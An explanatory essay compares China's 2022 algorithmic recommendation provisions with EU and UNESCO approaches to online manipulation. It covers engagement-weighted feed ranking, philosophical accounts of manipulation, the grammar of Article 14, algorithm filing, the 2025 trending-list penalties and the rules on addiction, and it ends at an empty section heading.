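# How Chinese Algorithmic Recommendation Rules and EU Manipulation Bans Define Illegitimate Influence

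## Recommender systems, manipulation and three ideas of its harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as the next clip in a video app, the posts in a social media feed or a list of trending searches. China has had national rules specifically for these systems since March 2022. The European Union regulates them through several laws, chiefly the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Its AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of artificial intelligence. Guidance on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also covers manipulation.

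None of the three treats influence as wrong in itself, since something has to come first in a feed and people will watch more of whatever does. Each treats some influence as wrong, but not all of them pick out the same kind. The underlying question is when and how a system that chooses what people see wrongs them. It helps to begin with the software, because many of the choices that might wrong a user come down to a short piece of arithmetic.

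### Ranking a feed

Companies want results such as advertising revenue, or users who still open the app next year. These goals are little help to a program choosing one video for one person now, because nobody can trace next year's revenue back to that choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason platforms rely on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, shares and watch time. Every item in a feed produces some reaction within moments, even if the user only scrolls past, and the program can learn from it.

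Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the usual sequence. The system gathers a pool of posts, looks up signals about the user and the posts, predicts what the user will do with each post, and ranks the posts. One signal is how many likes the user has given to posts on the same topic in the past 30 days. The predictions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will share it, like it, take a screenshot of it or click the "X" on it.

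That leaves the program with a dozen or more predictions for each post and a need for one number to sort by. The standard solution is to give each action a weight, multiply each prediction by its weight and add up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sign Σ means "the sum over all the actions". The item with the highest score goes to the top. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published essentially this formula in 2025, and China's Next Wave's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) reports that the weights can be positive or negative, so that a predicted "not interested" pulls a video down. Douyin's disclosure came months after the Chinese internet regulator had opened a campaign against the misuse of algorithms, as Feng, in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, noted. A leaked TikTok formula, which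 *What Makes TikTok Tick* reproduces in simplified form, has the same shape with four terms: liking, commenting, playing the video at all, and time spent playing it. (Play time enters as an estimated amount, not a probability. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.)

A recommender system might predict that a viewer has a 0.6 chance of finishing video A and a 0.3 chance of later rating it worthwhile. For video B, the chances are 0.4 and 0.7.

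| | Chance of finishing | Chance of a "worthwhile" rating | Score if only finishing counts | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Video B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If only finishing counts, A ranks first. If each prediction has a weight of one half, A scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and B ranks first with 0.55. A ranks first only when finishing carries more than two thirds of the total weight. The viewer and the videos are the same in each case, but the order changes with the weights, which people at the company choose.

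These choices have visible effects. YouTube used to rank videos by how likely people were to click on them, and sexualised, misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time in 2012, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In its early days, when most clips ran for 15 seconds, Douyin ranked mostly by completion rate, which is the "only finishing counts" column of the table. It now says that it balances many objectives. Most companies don't publish their weights, though X (formerly Twitter) is a partial exception. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, and the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm* confirms that the final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that takes the weights from a later release, gives 0.5 for a like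 and 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 seconds of viewing add as much to the raw score as a like predicted with certainty. Several adjustments follow the sum, so these figures don't give a fixed exchange rate between likes and viewing time.

Recommender software cannot observe what people value, so it cannot simply count it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry and watch addictive videos because they are tempted. A like is better evidence of value than a click, but neither measures value directly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) also distinguishes engagement from value, and gives this as the reason many systems also use signals other than engagement. The "worthwhile" rating in the example would be one such signal.

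*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) turns the gap into an equation. For an item i, the predicted engagement y is a sum of four parts:

y(i) = v(i) + b(i) + ξ(i) + e(i)

Here v is the item's true value to the user, b is the user's bias towards engaging with it in a particular way, ξ is noise from limited data, and e is the effort its producer has put into getting people to engage. Ranking by y rewards all four, but only v is worth anything to the user. The paper defines v as how the user would value the item on reflection, as opposed to an immediate, automatic preference. This definition makes a moral assumption, that a person's considered judgement has more authority than her impulses, which is close to what many philosophers have in mind when they object to manipulation. In the model, the producers manipulate users, and the platform's choice of weights determines how much that manipulation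 is rewarded.

### What counts as manipulation

Putting video A first may serve the viewer poorly without manipulating her. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists tactics as different as charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. It also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of why manipulation is wrong, when it is. Lawmakers have to answer both questions, and often do so in the same sentence.

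The best-known definition of manipulation for digital technology comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by finding and exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. A manipulator can lie, since a planted false belief is a hidden influence, or play on moods or mental shortcuts. Some weak points, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, are common to nearly everyone, while others are specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed,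 anxious or worthless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.

Some everyday cases are easy to classify under this definition. A nutrition label influences shoppers openly and helps them think, so it is not manipulative. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level, hoping people will take it without noticing why, is plausibly manipulative, although the benefit may justify it. Feeds are harder to classify because most users know in a general way that software ranks what they see, but very few could find out that a particular clip appeared one evening because they tend to keep watching when they are lonely. If an influence is hidden when people don't know what is affecting a particular decision, a feed's influence can be hidden even from users who know that an algorithm exists.

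The main objection is that plenty of manipulation is visible. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and the same is true of peer pressure and most guilt trips. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually attempts at hidden influence that fail as manipulation once the target notices them, because she can then take them into account like any other consideration. That may be right about guilt trips, which tend to work better when the target fails to recognise them. It is not convincing about nagging, because the teenager was never trying to be subtle and the parent who gives in knows why.

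A rival family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. In the version the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. The standard for attention applies fairly well to feeds. A feed that shows a user forty clips of a rare crime in a week may hide nothing and contain no false statement, yet still leave her badly mistaken about crime on her own street.

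Nagging is also a problem for this definition, because the worn-down parent has acquired no false belief or misplaced emotion. Defining manipulation as pressure short of coercion covers the parent but excludes Iago, who destroys Othello by insinuation and hardly pressures him. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) concludes that each definition captures only some of the clear cases. Noggle's more recent proposal is that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, which is a faulty belief or feeling in trickery and akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, in pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure works that way. The idea is attractive for feeds because it could cover a viewer who knows she should be asleep but watches one more clip, even though she has been neither deceived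 nor coerced.

A program that tests thousands of notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people longest may well settle on some that anyone would call manipulative if a designer had picked them on purpose. The hidden-influence definition requires intention, so it is not clear that anyone has manipulated the user. One can drop that requirement, keep it and accept that software on its own never manipulates, or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by indifference, as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to act. A related proposal faults designers who took too little care to keep their system away from manipulative methods. These last two look the most useful for regulation, because a company that can honestly deny it meant to exploit lonely users will find it harder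 to deny that it never checked whether its system did.

### Where the harm lies

People who agree that an influence is manipulative may disagree about why it is bad. Three explanations matter for comparing the Chinese, European and UNESCO texts.

On the autonomy account, manipulation is wrong because it bypasses or subverts a person's own decision-making, even if no other damage follows. Susser and colleagues hold this view. They accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but regard the loss of authorship over one's own life as the deeper harm. Sarah Buss raises the most serious objection. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation is benign or even valuable, with courtship as her main example, so an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all of it. Defenders can answer that someone acting on false beliefs or under pressure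 is less able to reach the goals she has set herself, which is a loss of autonomy in the ordinary sense. They can also say that the manipulation lovers would consent to is not the wrongful kind. The account is also hard to apply in practice, because a court can measure lost time and money more easily than it can establish that someone's judgement was not fully her own.

On the welfare account, manipulation is wrong because it damages people's health, money, time or relationships. This explains why a feed that keeps a fourteen-year-old awake seems worse than one that sells her father a second umbrella. But the account has difficulty explaining why most people think it is at least slightly wrong to trick an adult into a healthier diet. Similarly, the argument over nudges, small changes to how choices appear that steer people towards better ones, continued after their supporters showed that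 people benefit. Harm makes manipulation worse, but other things can also make it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does to its target.

Unlike the other two accounts, the social-order account treats the public as the injured party. It holds that manipulation is wrong when it disturbs public opinion, public security or shared values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not list this among its explanations of the wrong, though it mentions that systematic political manipulation may weaken democratic institutions. The account is much easier to find in legal texts. Article 1 of China's rules, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), includes national security and the "social and public interest"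 among their aims. Under Article 23, officials are to classify services partly by their "social mobilization capability", roughly their power to get large numbers of people to act together.

There is a reasonable case for looking beyond harm to the individual. If someone buys a million fake likes to push a rumour up a trending list, each reader loses a few seconds and perhaps believes one more false thing, but the damage to public debate could be considerable. A law that required an identifiable victim would not cover that damage. But if the government decides what counts as order, criticism of the government may count as disorder. A commentary in The Diplomat on the 2021 draft of the Chinese rules welcomed the provisions on addiction and price discrimination, but called the duty to promote mainstream values a way of preventing challenges to government control.

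The accounts lead to different conclusions in the following case. A video app predicts which of its users in a city would join a lawful march against a new waste incinerator. Without telling them, it moves posts about the march far down their feeds and replaces them with posts about cooking and football. The users enjoy their evening as much as they would have otherwise. They lose no money or sleep, and the incinerator would have gone ahead anyway. City officials regard the march as a threat to public calm.

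On the autonomy account, the app wronged these people because it secretly took a decision out of their hands. On the welfare account, it did nothing objectionable, since nobody is worse off. On the social-order account, if the officials' idea of order is the one that counts, the app would have been wrong to leave the posts at the top. Someone who understands social order as healthy public debate would reach the opposite verdict, so we can't apply this account until we specify whose idea of order it protects.

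Legal texts rarely follow a single account of the harm. The Chinese provisions that refer to social mobilisation also let users switch off personalised recommendations, which makes little sense except as a protection of autonomy.

### The rule-makers

The texts also differ in legal force. China's 2022 provisions are a departmental rule, which ranks below national laws and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Where a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, it applies instead of the provisions, according to DigiChina's translation of Article 2. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, adopted the provisions with the agreement of the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, and it coordinates their enforcement under Article 3. An EU regulation, such as the Digital Services Act or the AI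 Act, ranks much higher in its own system. It binds companies directly in every member state and takes precedence over conflicting national law. Parts of EU consumer law are directives, which each member state must write into its own law. A UNESCO recommendation is not binding, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, though member states adopt it at the organisation's General Conference and report on what they have done about it.

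## China's rules against manipulating rankings and public opinion

Article 14 of the 2022 provisions covers fake popularity and rigged rankings. A company that runs a recommender system may not use algorithms to register false accounts, trade accounts illegally, manipulate users' accounts, or fake likes, comments and reposts. In deciding what to display, it also may not use algorithms to hide information, recommend something excessively, manipulate topic lists or the order of search results, or control trending searches. The article ends with a phrase about influencing online public opinion and evading supervision, but it is hard to tell how much of the article that phrase governs.

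Article 14 applies only to companies that run recommender systems. A publicity agency that buys a million likes for a client doesn't run one, so officials need another rule to punish it. In July 2026 the regulator proposed one in a draft revision of China's general regulation on internet services. The draft would forbid using multiple accounts to manufacture false hot topics, according to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻.

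### The comma in Article 14

In the Chinese original, which DigiChina prints beneath its translation, the list of ranking tricks ends with a general phrase, "interfering with how information appears" (干预信息呈现). A comma follows, then the verb 实施 ("carry out") and the acts of influencing online opinion or evading supervision. No word meaning "or", "and" or "in order to" connects the two parts.

On a narrow reading, the closing phrase of Article 14 limits the list, so interfering with a ranking breaks the article only if the company thereby influences public opinion or evades supervision. On a broad reading, interfering with a ranking is an offence by itself, and influencing public opinion is a further one. For example, a shopping app that quietly puts its own rice cooker at the top of every search for rice cookers breaks the ranking ban on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, because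 hardly anyone would say this influences public opinion.

English translations differ on whether the provisions ban influencing online public opinion in general or only rigging lists to do so. DigiChina's translation puts a semicolon before "or to carry out acts influencing online public opinion", which supports the broad reading. Sabio's translation, in *Administrative Rules on Radio and Television*, a page that contains the 2022 provisions despite its title, forbids companies to rig lists "to intervene in information presentation or to have any act of influencing" opinion, which makes influence one of the alternative purposes of rigging. These purposes exclude very little, because rigging a list always intervenes in presentation, so rigging one to promote a rice cooker is still illegal. But a company that sways opinion without touching its rankings or displays, for instance by sending automated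 private messages, would break this rule only under DigiChina's translation.

| | Rigging a product search, with no effect on public opinion | Influencing public opinion without changing what the platform displays |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of the Chinese | Outside the ranking ban | Outside the ranking ban |
| DigiChina's translation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sabio's translation | Forbidden | Outside the ranking ban |

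Another English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), appears to be a machine translation. Its wording, "and conduct behaviors that influence online public opinion", is closer to the Chinese but does not settle the meaning.

The grammar favors the narrow reading. Article 14 uses 或者 ("or") four times, so the drafters could easily have added a fifth before the closing words. Article 15 has the same structure. It bars companies from unreasonably restricting or obstructing other internet services, followed by a comma and 实施 monopoly and unfair competition. The closing words there describe the kind of wrong the restrictions amount to, and Sabio translates them that way, though not in Article 14. The August 2021 draft also supports the narrow reading. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation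 Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021) reproduces its ban on fake likes, which also ended with a comma and 实施, followed by the falsifying and hijacking of traffic. Faking likes is one way of falsifying traffic, so the closing words describe the same conduct.

That draft also named "self-preferencing", meaning a company favouring its own products, which would have covered the rice cooker. The final Article 14 does not contain the word. Unfair competition moved to the new Article 15, which protects other internet services. On the narrow reading, a rival rice cooker maker has to rely on Article 15 or on competition law.

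The regulator's own summary helps a little. 齐鲁晚报's *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), a newspaper reprint of the regulator's questions and answers, summarizes Articles 14 and 15 together as a ban on using algorithms for acts that influence online opinion, evade supervision, or amount to monopoly or unfair competition. It doesn't mention rigged lists, which would be odd if rigging were an offence in its own right. But it doesn't limit influence to ranking tricks either, so it fits both the narrow reading on rice cookers and DigiChina's reading on private messages. A company would still be unwise to rely on the grammar, because Article 34 leaves interpretation to the regulator and the three agencies that issued the provisions with it.

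The choice of reading may matter less than it seems for a trending list, because almost anything a company does to the list influences public opinion. The provisions set no threshold, and Article 14 does not require an official to show that the company deceived users, that many people changed their minds or that anyone lost money.

Taken literally, a ban on influencing public opinion would also forbid things that the same provisions order companies to do. The July 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 2 August 2026, would remove that difficulty. According to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a summary from the business news outlet Yicai, it would ban using algorithms to "disrupt" (扰乱) online opinion, where Article 14 has "influence" (影响). "Disrupt" is the more sensible word, but it brings in the social-order account directly, which raises the question of whose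 idea of order counts. The draft's answer is in Article 3, which requires internet services and their supervisors to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and follow socialist core values, according to the text from the regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026).

### What platforms must promote and hide

Article 6 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to uphold a mainstream value orientation, meaning content in line with officially endorsed values, and to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to do this on front pages, trending searches, selected topics, lists and pop-up windows. Article 14, which also covers trending searches, selections and lists, prohibits companies from "intervening" (干预) in how information appears. Article 11 uses the same term when it requires them to set up "manual intervention" (人工干预).

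Suppose a trending list ranks topics by number of searches, and an actor's divorce has 800,000 while a volunteer rescue team has 500,000. If the company doubles the rescue team's total, the team moves to first place. If it does this because the team's sponsor paid, it has manipulated the list, and Article 14 applies as long as the result counts as influencing public opinion. But if an editor makes the same change because the story expresses mainstream values, the company has done what Article 11 requires.

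Weibo, a microblogging platform with one of China's best-known trending lists, has openly described this kind of adjustment. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (李, 雷 and 周, 2025) reports a talk that Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, gave on 30 March 2025 at an event organised by a bureau of the regulator. Media organisations can attach labels such as "official response" or "themed publicity" to their posts, and Weibo gives their original content extra weight according to the label. Since 2024 it has also put more "positive energy" topics on the trending list and given them extra traffic. Wang said that 96% of the current-affairs topics that trended in 2024 came from media organisations.

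Hiding things works in a similar way. Article 14 forbids companies to "shield" information. Under Article 9, though, they must maintain databases for recognising unlawful and harmful material, stop transmitting whatever is unlawful, prevent it from spreading and report it. "Harmful" information is a separate category from unlawful information, and companies handle it under an older set of content rules. (Article 9 also has a more ordinary duty: if a company finds synthetic material without a label, it must add one before passing the material on.)

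Article 13 requires a licence for news services. It forbids companies to generate fake news or to distribute news from organisations outside a scope that the state determines. The ban on distribution applies even when the news is accurate.

Article 10 covers the profile from which the system predicts what a user will like. Companies may not record keywords for unlawful or harmful information as a user's interests, or use them as tags for choosing what to recommend. Reading repeatedly about a forbidden subject should therefore not lead the feed to recommend more of it. This could protect someone drawn to illegal gambling, but it also means that a person interested in a banned political subject gets a feed that reflects all her interests except that one, and she may never notice. The 2021 draft also barred discriminatory or biased tags, which would have protected people from how a company classified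 them, but the final version dropped this.

Article 12 is milder because it only encourages companies to remove duplicate items, break up runs of similar content and make their ranking rules easier to understand. The draft required them to do this.

A rule can consistently forbid an act for one purpose and require it for another. A newspaper can forbid an editor to sell space on the front page and still expect her to put important stories there. The problem with the Chinese rules is that the government decides which purposes are good, and Article 14 gives users no separate protection against promotion that serves those purposes. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, an undisclosed boost for an officially favoured topic is as manipulative as one for a sponsor. Article 16 requires companies to publish the basic principles and purposes of their algorithms, but readers can't learn from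 a general description why a particular topic is ranked first today.

### Filing an algorithm with the state

Article 24 requires companies to file their algorithms with the government if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions define neither phrase. A video app where millions of people comment on the news plainly qualifies, but a tool that ranks spare parts for mechanics probably doesn't, even if it has many users and steers them towards overpriced parts.

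A company has ten working days from the start of the service to file. It submits:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it uses the algorithm
- the type of algorithm
- a report in which it assesses the algorithm itself
- the information it intends to make public

Under Article 25, officials have 30 working days to register a complete filing, issue a number and publish it. If documents are missing, they refuse to register the filing and explain why. Registration is not a licence to operate, since the service is already running and completeness is the article's only test. Article 26 then requires the company to display the number on its site or app, with a link to the public information. The company has ten working days to report changes, and 20 to cancel the filing after it closes the service.

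The same companies must carry out a security assessment under Article 27, following separate state rules. Officials can also carry out their own assessments under Article 28, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. For this purpose, companies must keep network logs and provide data and technical help. The grading under Article 23 also depends on the number of users, the type of content, the importance of the data and how far the service interferes with what users do.

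The choice of trigger makes sense if the main worry is about effects on groups. A person can notice that an app has overcharged her, but no single user can see that a list has drawn a city's attention towards one story, so someone with access to the system has to check. That argument would apply in any country. In 2022 the regulator gave a broader explanation, saying that misuse of algorithms disturbs the order of communication, the market and society, and creates challenges for ideological security as well as for fairness and users' rights. Zheng Hao, a commentator in the electronics industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2022), also wanted assessments to cover ideological risks alongside unfairness and ethical problems.

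Officials may find it hard to check these assessments, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an essay by a Chinese IT professional translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If a forbidden post appears, an inspector knows at once that a company's content review failed. But the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only as statistics, over a long time and many users, so it is difficult to tell a serious audit from a perfunctory one. The essay still welcomes the provisions.

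The filing system has remained in use despite such doubts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the registry has become a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. According to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, later rules on generative AI, synthetic media and the labelling of AI content refer back to the same trigger. The July 2026 draft keeps that trigger for security assessments.

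### The September 2025 penalties

Chinese authorities targeted manipulated trending topics well before the best-documented penalties. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) reports that four agencies opened a campaign in November 2024 against manipulated trending topics, price discrimination and algorithms that put pressure on delivery workers. Weibo later added short labels explaining the terms on its trending list, according to 王's *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025), which also describes other companies' disclosures.

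In September 2025 the regulator acted against five platforms over their trending lists. Caixin's *China's Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) dates the actions to 11 September for the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu, 20 September for Weibo and the video app Kuaishou, and 23 September for the news app Toutiao and UC Browser.

Chinese authorities complained that celebrity gossip and trivia had filled the lists on Weibo and Kuaishou. According to Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, the authorities issued warnings, ordered the companies to correct the problem by a deadline and held the people responsible to account. Despite its headline, Reuters' *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025) describes summonses, warnings and correction orders, not fines. Both companies accepted the penalties. Weibo promised to upgrade its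 algorithms and give topics of public value more prominence than celebrity trivia, and Kuaishou promised more diverse topics.

In these accounts, the regulator faulted both companies for not intervening enough to keep gossip from the top, which is close to the opposite of what Article 14 forbids. It did not accuse either company of taking money or faking searches, and the charges are consistent with gossip being at the top because people were looking for it.

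The legal basis also differed. Marketing-Interactive reported that, for Xiaohongshu, the regulator cited its rules on the "ecological governance" of online content, in force since March 2020. Luo and Li describe the same rules as the foundation of the wider campaign. The rules themselves, 国家互联网信息办公室's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), define such governance as promoting positive energy and dealing with unlawful and harmful information. Under Article 31 of the 2022 provisions, regulators can directly issue a warning for a breach of Article 14, and impose fines in serious cases, but Article 32 refers breaches of Articles 6, 11 and 13 to other laws and rules. Regulators are therefore likely to use the 2020 rules first when a company fails to fill its trending list with suitable topics.

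The regulator's campaign that autumn also covered "negative and pessimistic sentiments". Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that creators associated with "lying flat", the idea of opting out of overwork and ambition, disappeared from Douyin and the video site Bilibili. The platforms' administrators cited content violations without giving details. Meanwhile, major platforms promoted stories that encouraged young people to stay optimistic in low-paid jobs.

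### Information control and protection from fakery

Some Chinese scholars describe control of opinion as the policy's purpose and approve of it. *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, by 万, a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, quotes Xi Jinping's call to steer algorithms with mainstream values and improve the ability to guide public opinion. It identifies the policy's aims as leadership, management and control of discourse.

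The American law firm Arnold & Porter read Article 14 quite differently. Its *Have Your Websites and Online Services Become Unlawful in China?* (2022) places the article under competition and consumer protection, beside the ban on anticompetitive algorithms. This has some precedent in China. Earlier rules on search engines, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Search Services Management Regulations*, require objective and fair results and forbid companies to seek improper gain by cutting links or supplying false information. The essay in CSIS's translation applies the same idea to politics, arguing that recommendation systems can covertly steer voters and that the provisions restrain them. Its examples include Cambridge Analytica and the Brexit referendum. The evidence that targeting changed the referendum's result is weak, but the worry doesn't depend on that case.

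The ban on fake accounts and likes is good evidence for the protective reading. It has no condition about public opinion, so it covers both a platform that fakes praise for a restaurant and one that fakes support for a policy. In the restaurant case, it protects diners from being misled and competing restaurants from losing customers as a result. Article 15, added in the final provisions, also protects competing internet services more explicitly than the draft did.

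The rest of Article 14 fits the protective reading less well. It doesn't mention payment or distinguish labelled advertisements from concealed ones, as one would expect of a rule meant to protect people from paid prominence. "Evading supervision" wrongs the regulator whether or not it harms users. Articles 14 and 15 are also in the chapter on information services, not the separate chapter on users' rights. Officials could still use Article 14 against a company that sells places on its trending list, which would benefit the list's users. But if the narrow reading is right, the article would apply because the sale influenced public opinion.

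In practice the two concerns are often mixed. *从公共镜像到算法商品* (吴 and 王, 2025), a Chinese study of trending lists, criticizes platforms for selling users' attention and hiding how the ranking works. It recommends clear labels and prices for paid places and a crackdown on the underground trade in them. Anyone worried about consumers could support these measures. The study also warns that the lists erode mainstream values and weaken the principle that the Party controls the media, and it recommends a licensing system.

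Businesses now benefit as well. In June 2026 the regulator released a self-regulatory pact under which platforms are to remove false and defamatory claims about companies and entrepreneurs and watch trending topics more closely. MLex's *China pushes platforms to curb misinformation on businesses, entrepreneurs* (2026) reports that they must also restrict AI-generated negative content about business. These measures could protect a company from a paid smear campaign, but also from a customer's accurate complaint if it was written with a chatbot.

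## China's rules against inducing addiction

Article 8 of the 2022 provisions bars companies from setting up algorithmic models that violate laws or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption", in DigiChina's translation. This covers a feed that keeps people watching for hours because it predicts their interests well, even if it uses no fake likes or rigged lists. Companies must also regularly review their algorithms, including the models, the data and the results of using them. Article 8 contains the provisions' only rule on inducing addiction (诱导沉迷) that applies to adults.

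### What Article 8 leaves open

The provisions do not define addiction. The Chinese word, 沉迷, is an everyday term for being absorbed in something to excess. Article 8 sets no threshold in hours of use, and officials do not have to show a medical diagnosis, that the company deceived anyone, or that a user tried to stop and couldn't.

Article 8 gives an official no way to choose between a time limit and a test of lost control when deciding whether a feed induces addiction. Suppose a nurse watches four hours of cooking videos on her day off and enjoys all of them, while a student watches for forty minutes every night after deciding not to, and sleeps badly. A limit of two hours a day would flag only the nurse's feed, while a test of lost control would flag only the student's.

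There is a case for leaving a threshold in hours out of Article 8, since video game researchers have failed for years to agree on one. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) describe this disagreement in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*. One study they cite counts two hours a day as heavy play, while another starts at 30 hours a week. The World Health Organization recognised a "gaming disorder" in 2019, but scholars still dispute whether it is a disorder or a symptom of other troubles, and a person's total playing time explains little of the variation in wellbeing. In one set of interviews, people described their gaming as a disorder when it interfered with what they wanted to be and do in life. Serious esports players, who also play a great deal, described it as part of who they were. If the same is true of feeds, the student has the problem and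 the nurse doesn't. But Article 8 also omits the test of lost control, so the regulator has to decide.

The ban does not require proof of deception, so it is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Article 8 can apply to endless scrolling, for example, even though users can see it. The company must "lead" or "induce" (诱导) the user, which presumably excludes cases where someone just likes the programme. It is unclear whether the company must intend this, but its duty to review results makes ignorance a poor excuse. A company that looks at how people use its app will notice accounts that are active for ten hours a day. This reasoning is close to Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of indifference.

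Two other points of wording could matter in a dispute. First, Article 8 forbids companies to set up an algorithmic *model* (算法模型) of this kind. That covers a recommender trained to maximise watch time, but does not obviously cover a cash reward for watching or a cliffhanger. Second, the reference to law and ethics is ambiguous. DigiChina's translation treats inducing addiction as an example of an illegal or unethical model, but a company could argue that the Chinese text forbids only addictive models that are also illegal or unethical, and that its own is neither. DigiChina's reading is more natural, since the sentence lists addiction and overspending and then adds 等 ("and the like") before naming the general category.

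The August 2021 draft, which Toner and colleagues translated, differed in several ways from the final text.

| | 2021 draft | Final provisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must not offend against | Public order and good customs | Laws and regulations, or ethics and morals |
| Kind of spending | High-value | Excessive |
| Highest fine for an addictive model | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| What users may do with their tags | Choose, revise or delete them | Choose or delete them |
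| When an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests | The user may demand an explanation and a remedy | The company must explain and bear liability according to law |

"Public order and good customs" is a standard from Chinese civil law under which courts can treat a contract as void. It supports the social-order account. The final wording, "ethics and morals", supports that account less clearly, although it doesn't specify whose ethics count. The change from "high-value" to "excessive" spending is easier to interpret. It fits the welfare account because it shifts the concern from expensive purchases, such as a rich man's watch, to spending that may be excessive for the buyer, such as a pensioner's 3,000 yuan of virtual gifts to a livestreamer.

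The higher fine is still small, at about 14,000 US dollars. As with Article 14, officials can impose it only in serious cases or if the company refuses to correct the problem.

### Protecting health and protecting choice

Article 18 adds rules for minors. Companies must make it easy for minors to find information that benefits their physical and mental health, for example by building a special mode. They may not push material that could lead a child to copy dangerous behaviour, violate "social morals" or pick up bad habits, and they may not use recommendation to lead minors into internet addiction. The ban on pushing such material requires only a possible effect on health. These rules mostly fit the welfare account, though the reference to morals also reflects a concern for social order.

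Article 18's ban on addicting minors also omits two of the conditions in Article 8. It applies to using a recommendation service, not to setting up a model, and it doesn't mention law or ethics. A company could therefore break Article 18 by using a ranking model to keep a twelve-year-old watching, even if the model is acceptable for adults. The provisions set their own fine for breaking Article 8, but for Article 18 they refer officials to other laws and rules.

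Article 17, by contrast, requires companies to give users either an option that doesn't target them individually or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the company must stop using it at once. Users can also choose or delete the tags that the system uses to describe them. A woman who deletes "weight loss" from her profile doesn't have to show that weight-loss videos made her ill, or give any other reason.

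So Article 17 protects choice, while Articles 8 and 18 mainly protect health and money. Protecting choice does not always protect health. A user who turns off personalisation may get a feed of the country's most popular clips, which could keep her up just as late. Another user may leave personalisation on, knowing exactly what it does, and ruin his sleep. In his case the service would not breach Article 17, but it might breach Article 8.

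The off switch is limited as a remedy for compulsive use because it relies on a decision that compulsive users find hard to make. It is more useful when people decide in advance. Turning off recommendations in the morning makes it a little easier to resist scrolling that evening, provided that the setting stays off and is easy to find. Article 17 requires companies to make the switch convenient but doesn't require them to make the unpersonalised feed the default.

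The final provisions did strengthen enforcement of the switch requirement. Under the draft, officials could directly fine a company over user tags, but had to rely on other laws if it failed to offer the switch. Under the final version, they can directly fine a company for violating any part of Article 17.

### The campaign against "information cocoons"

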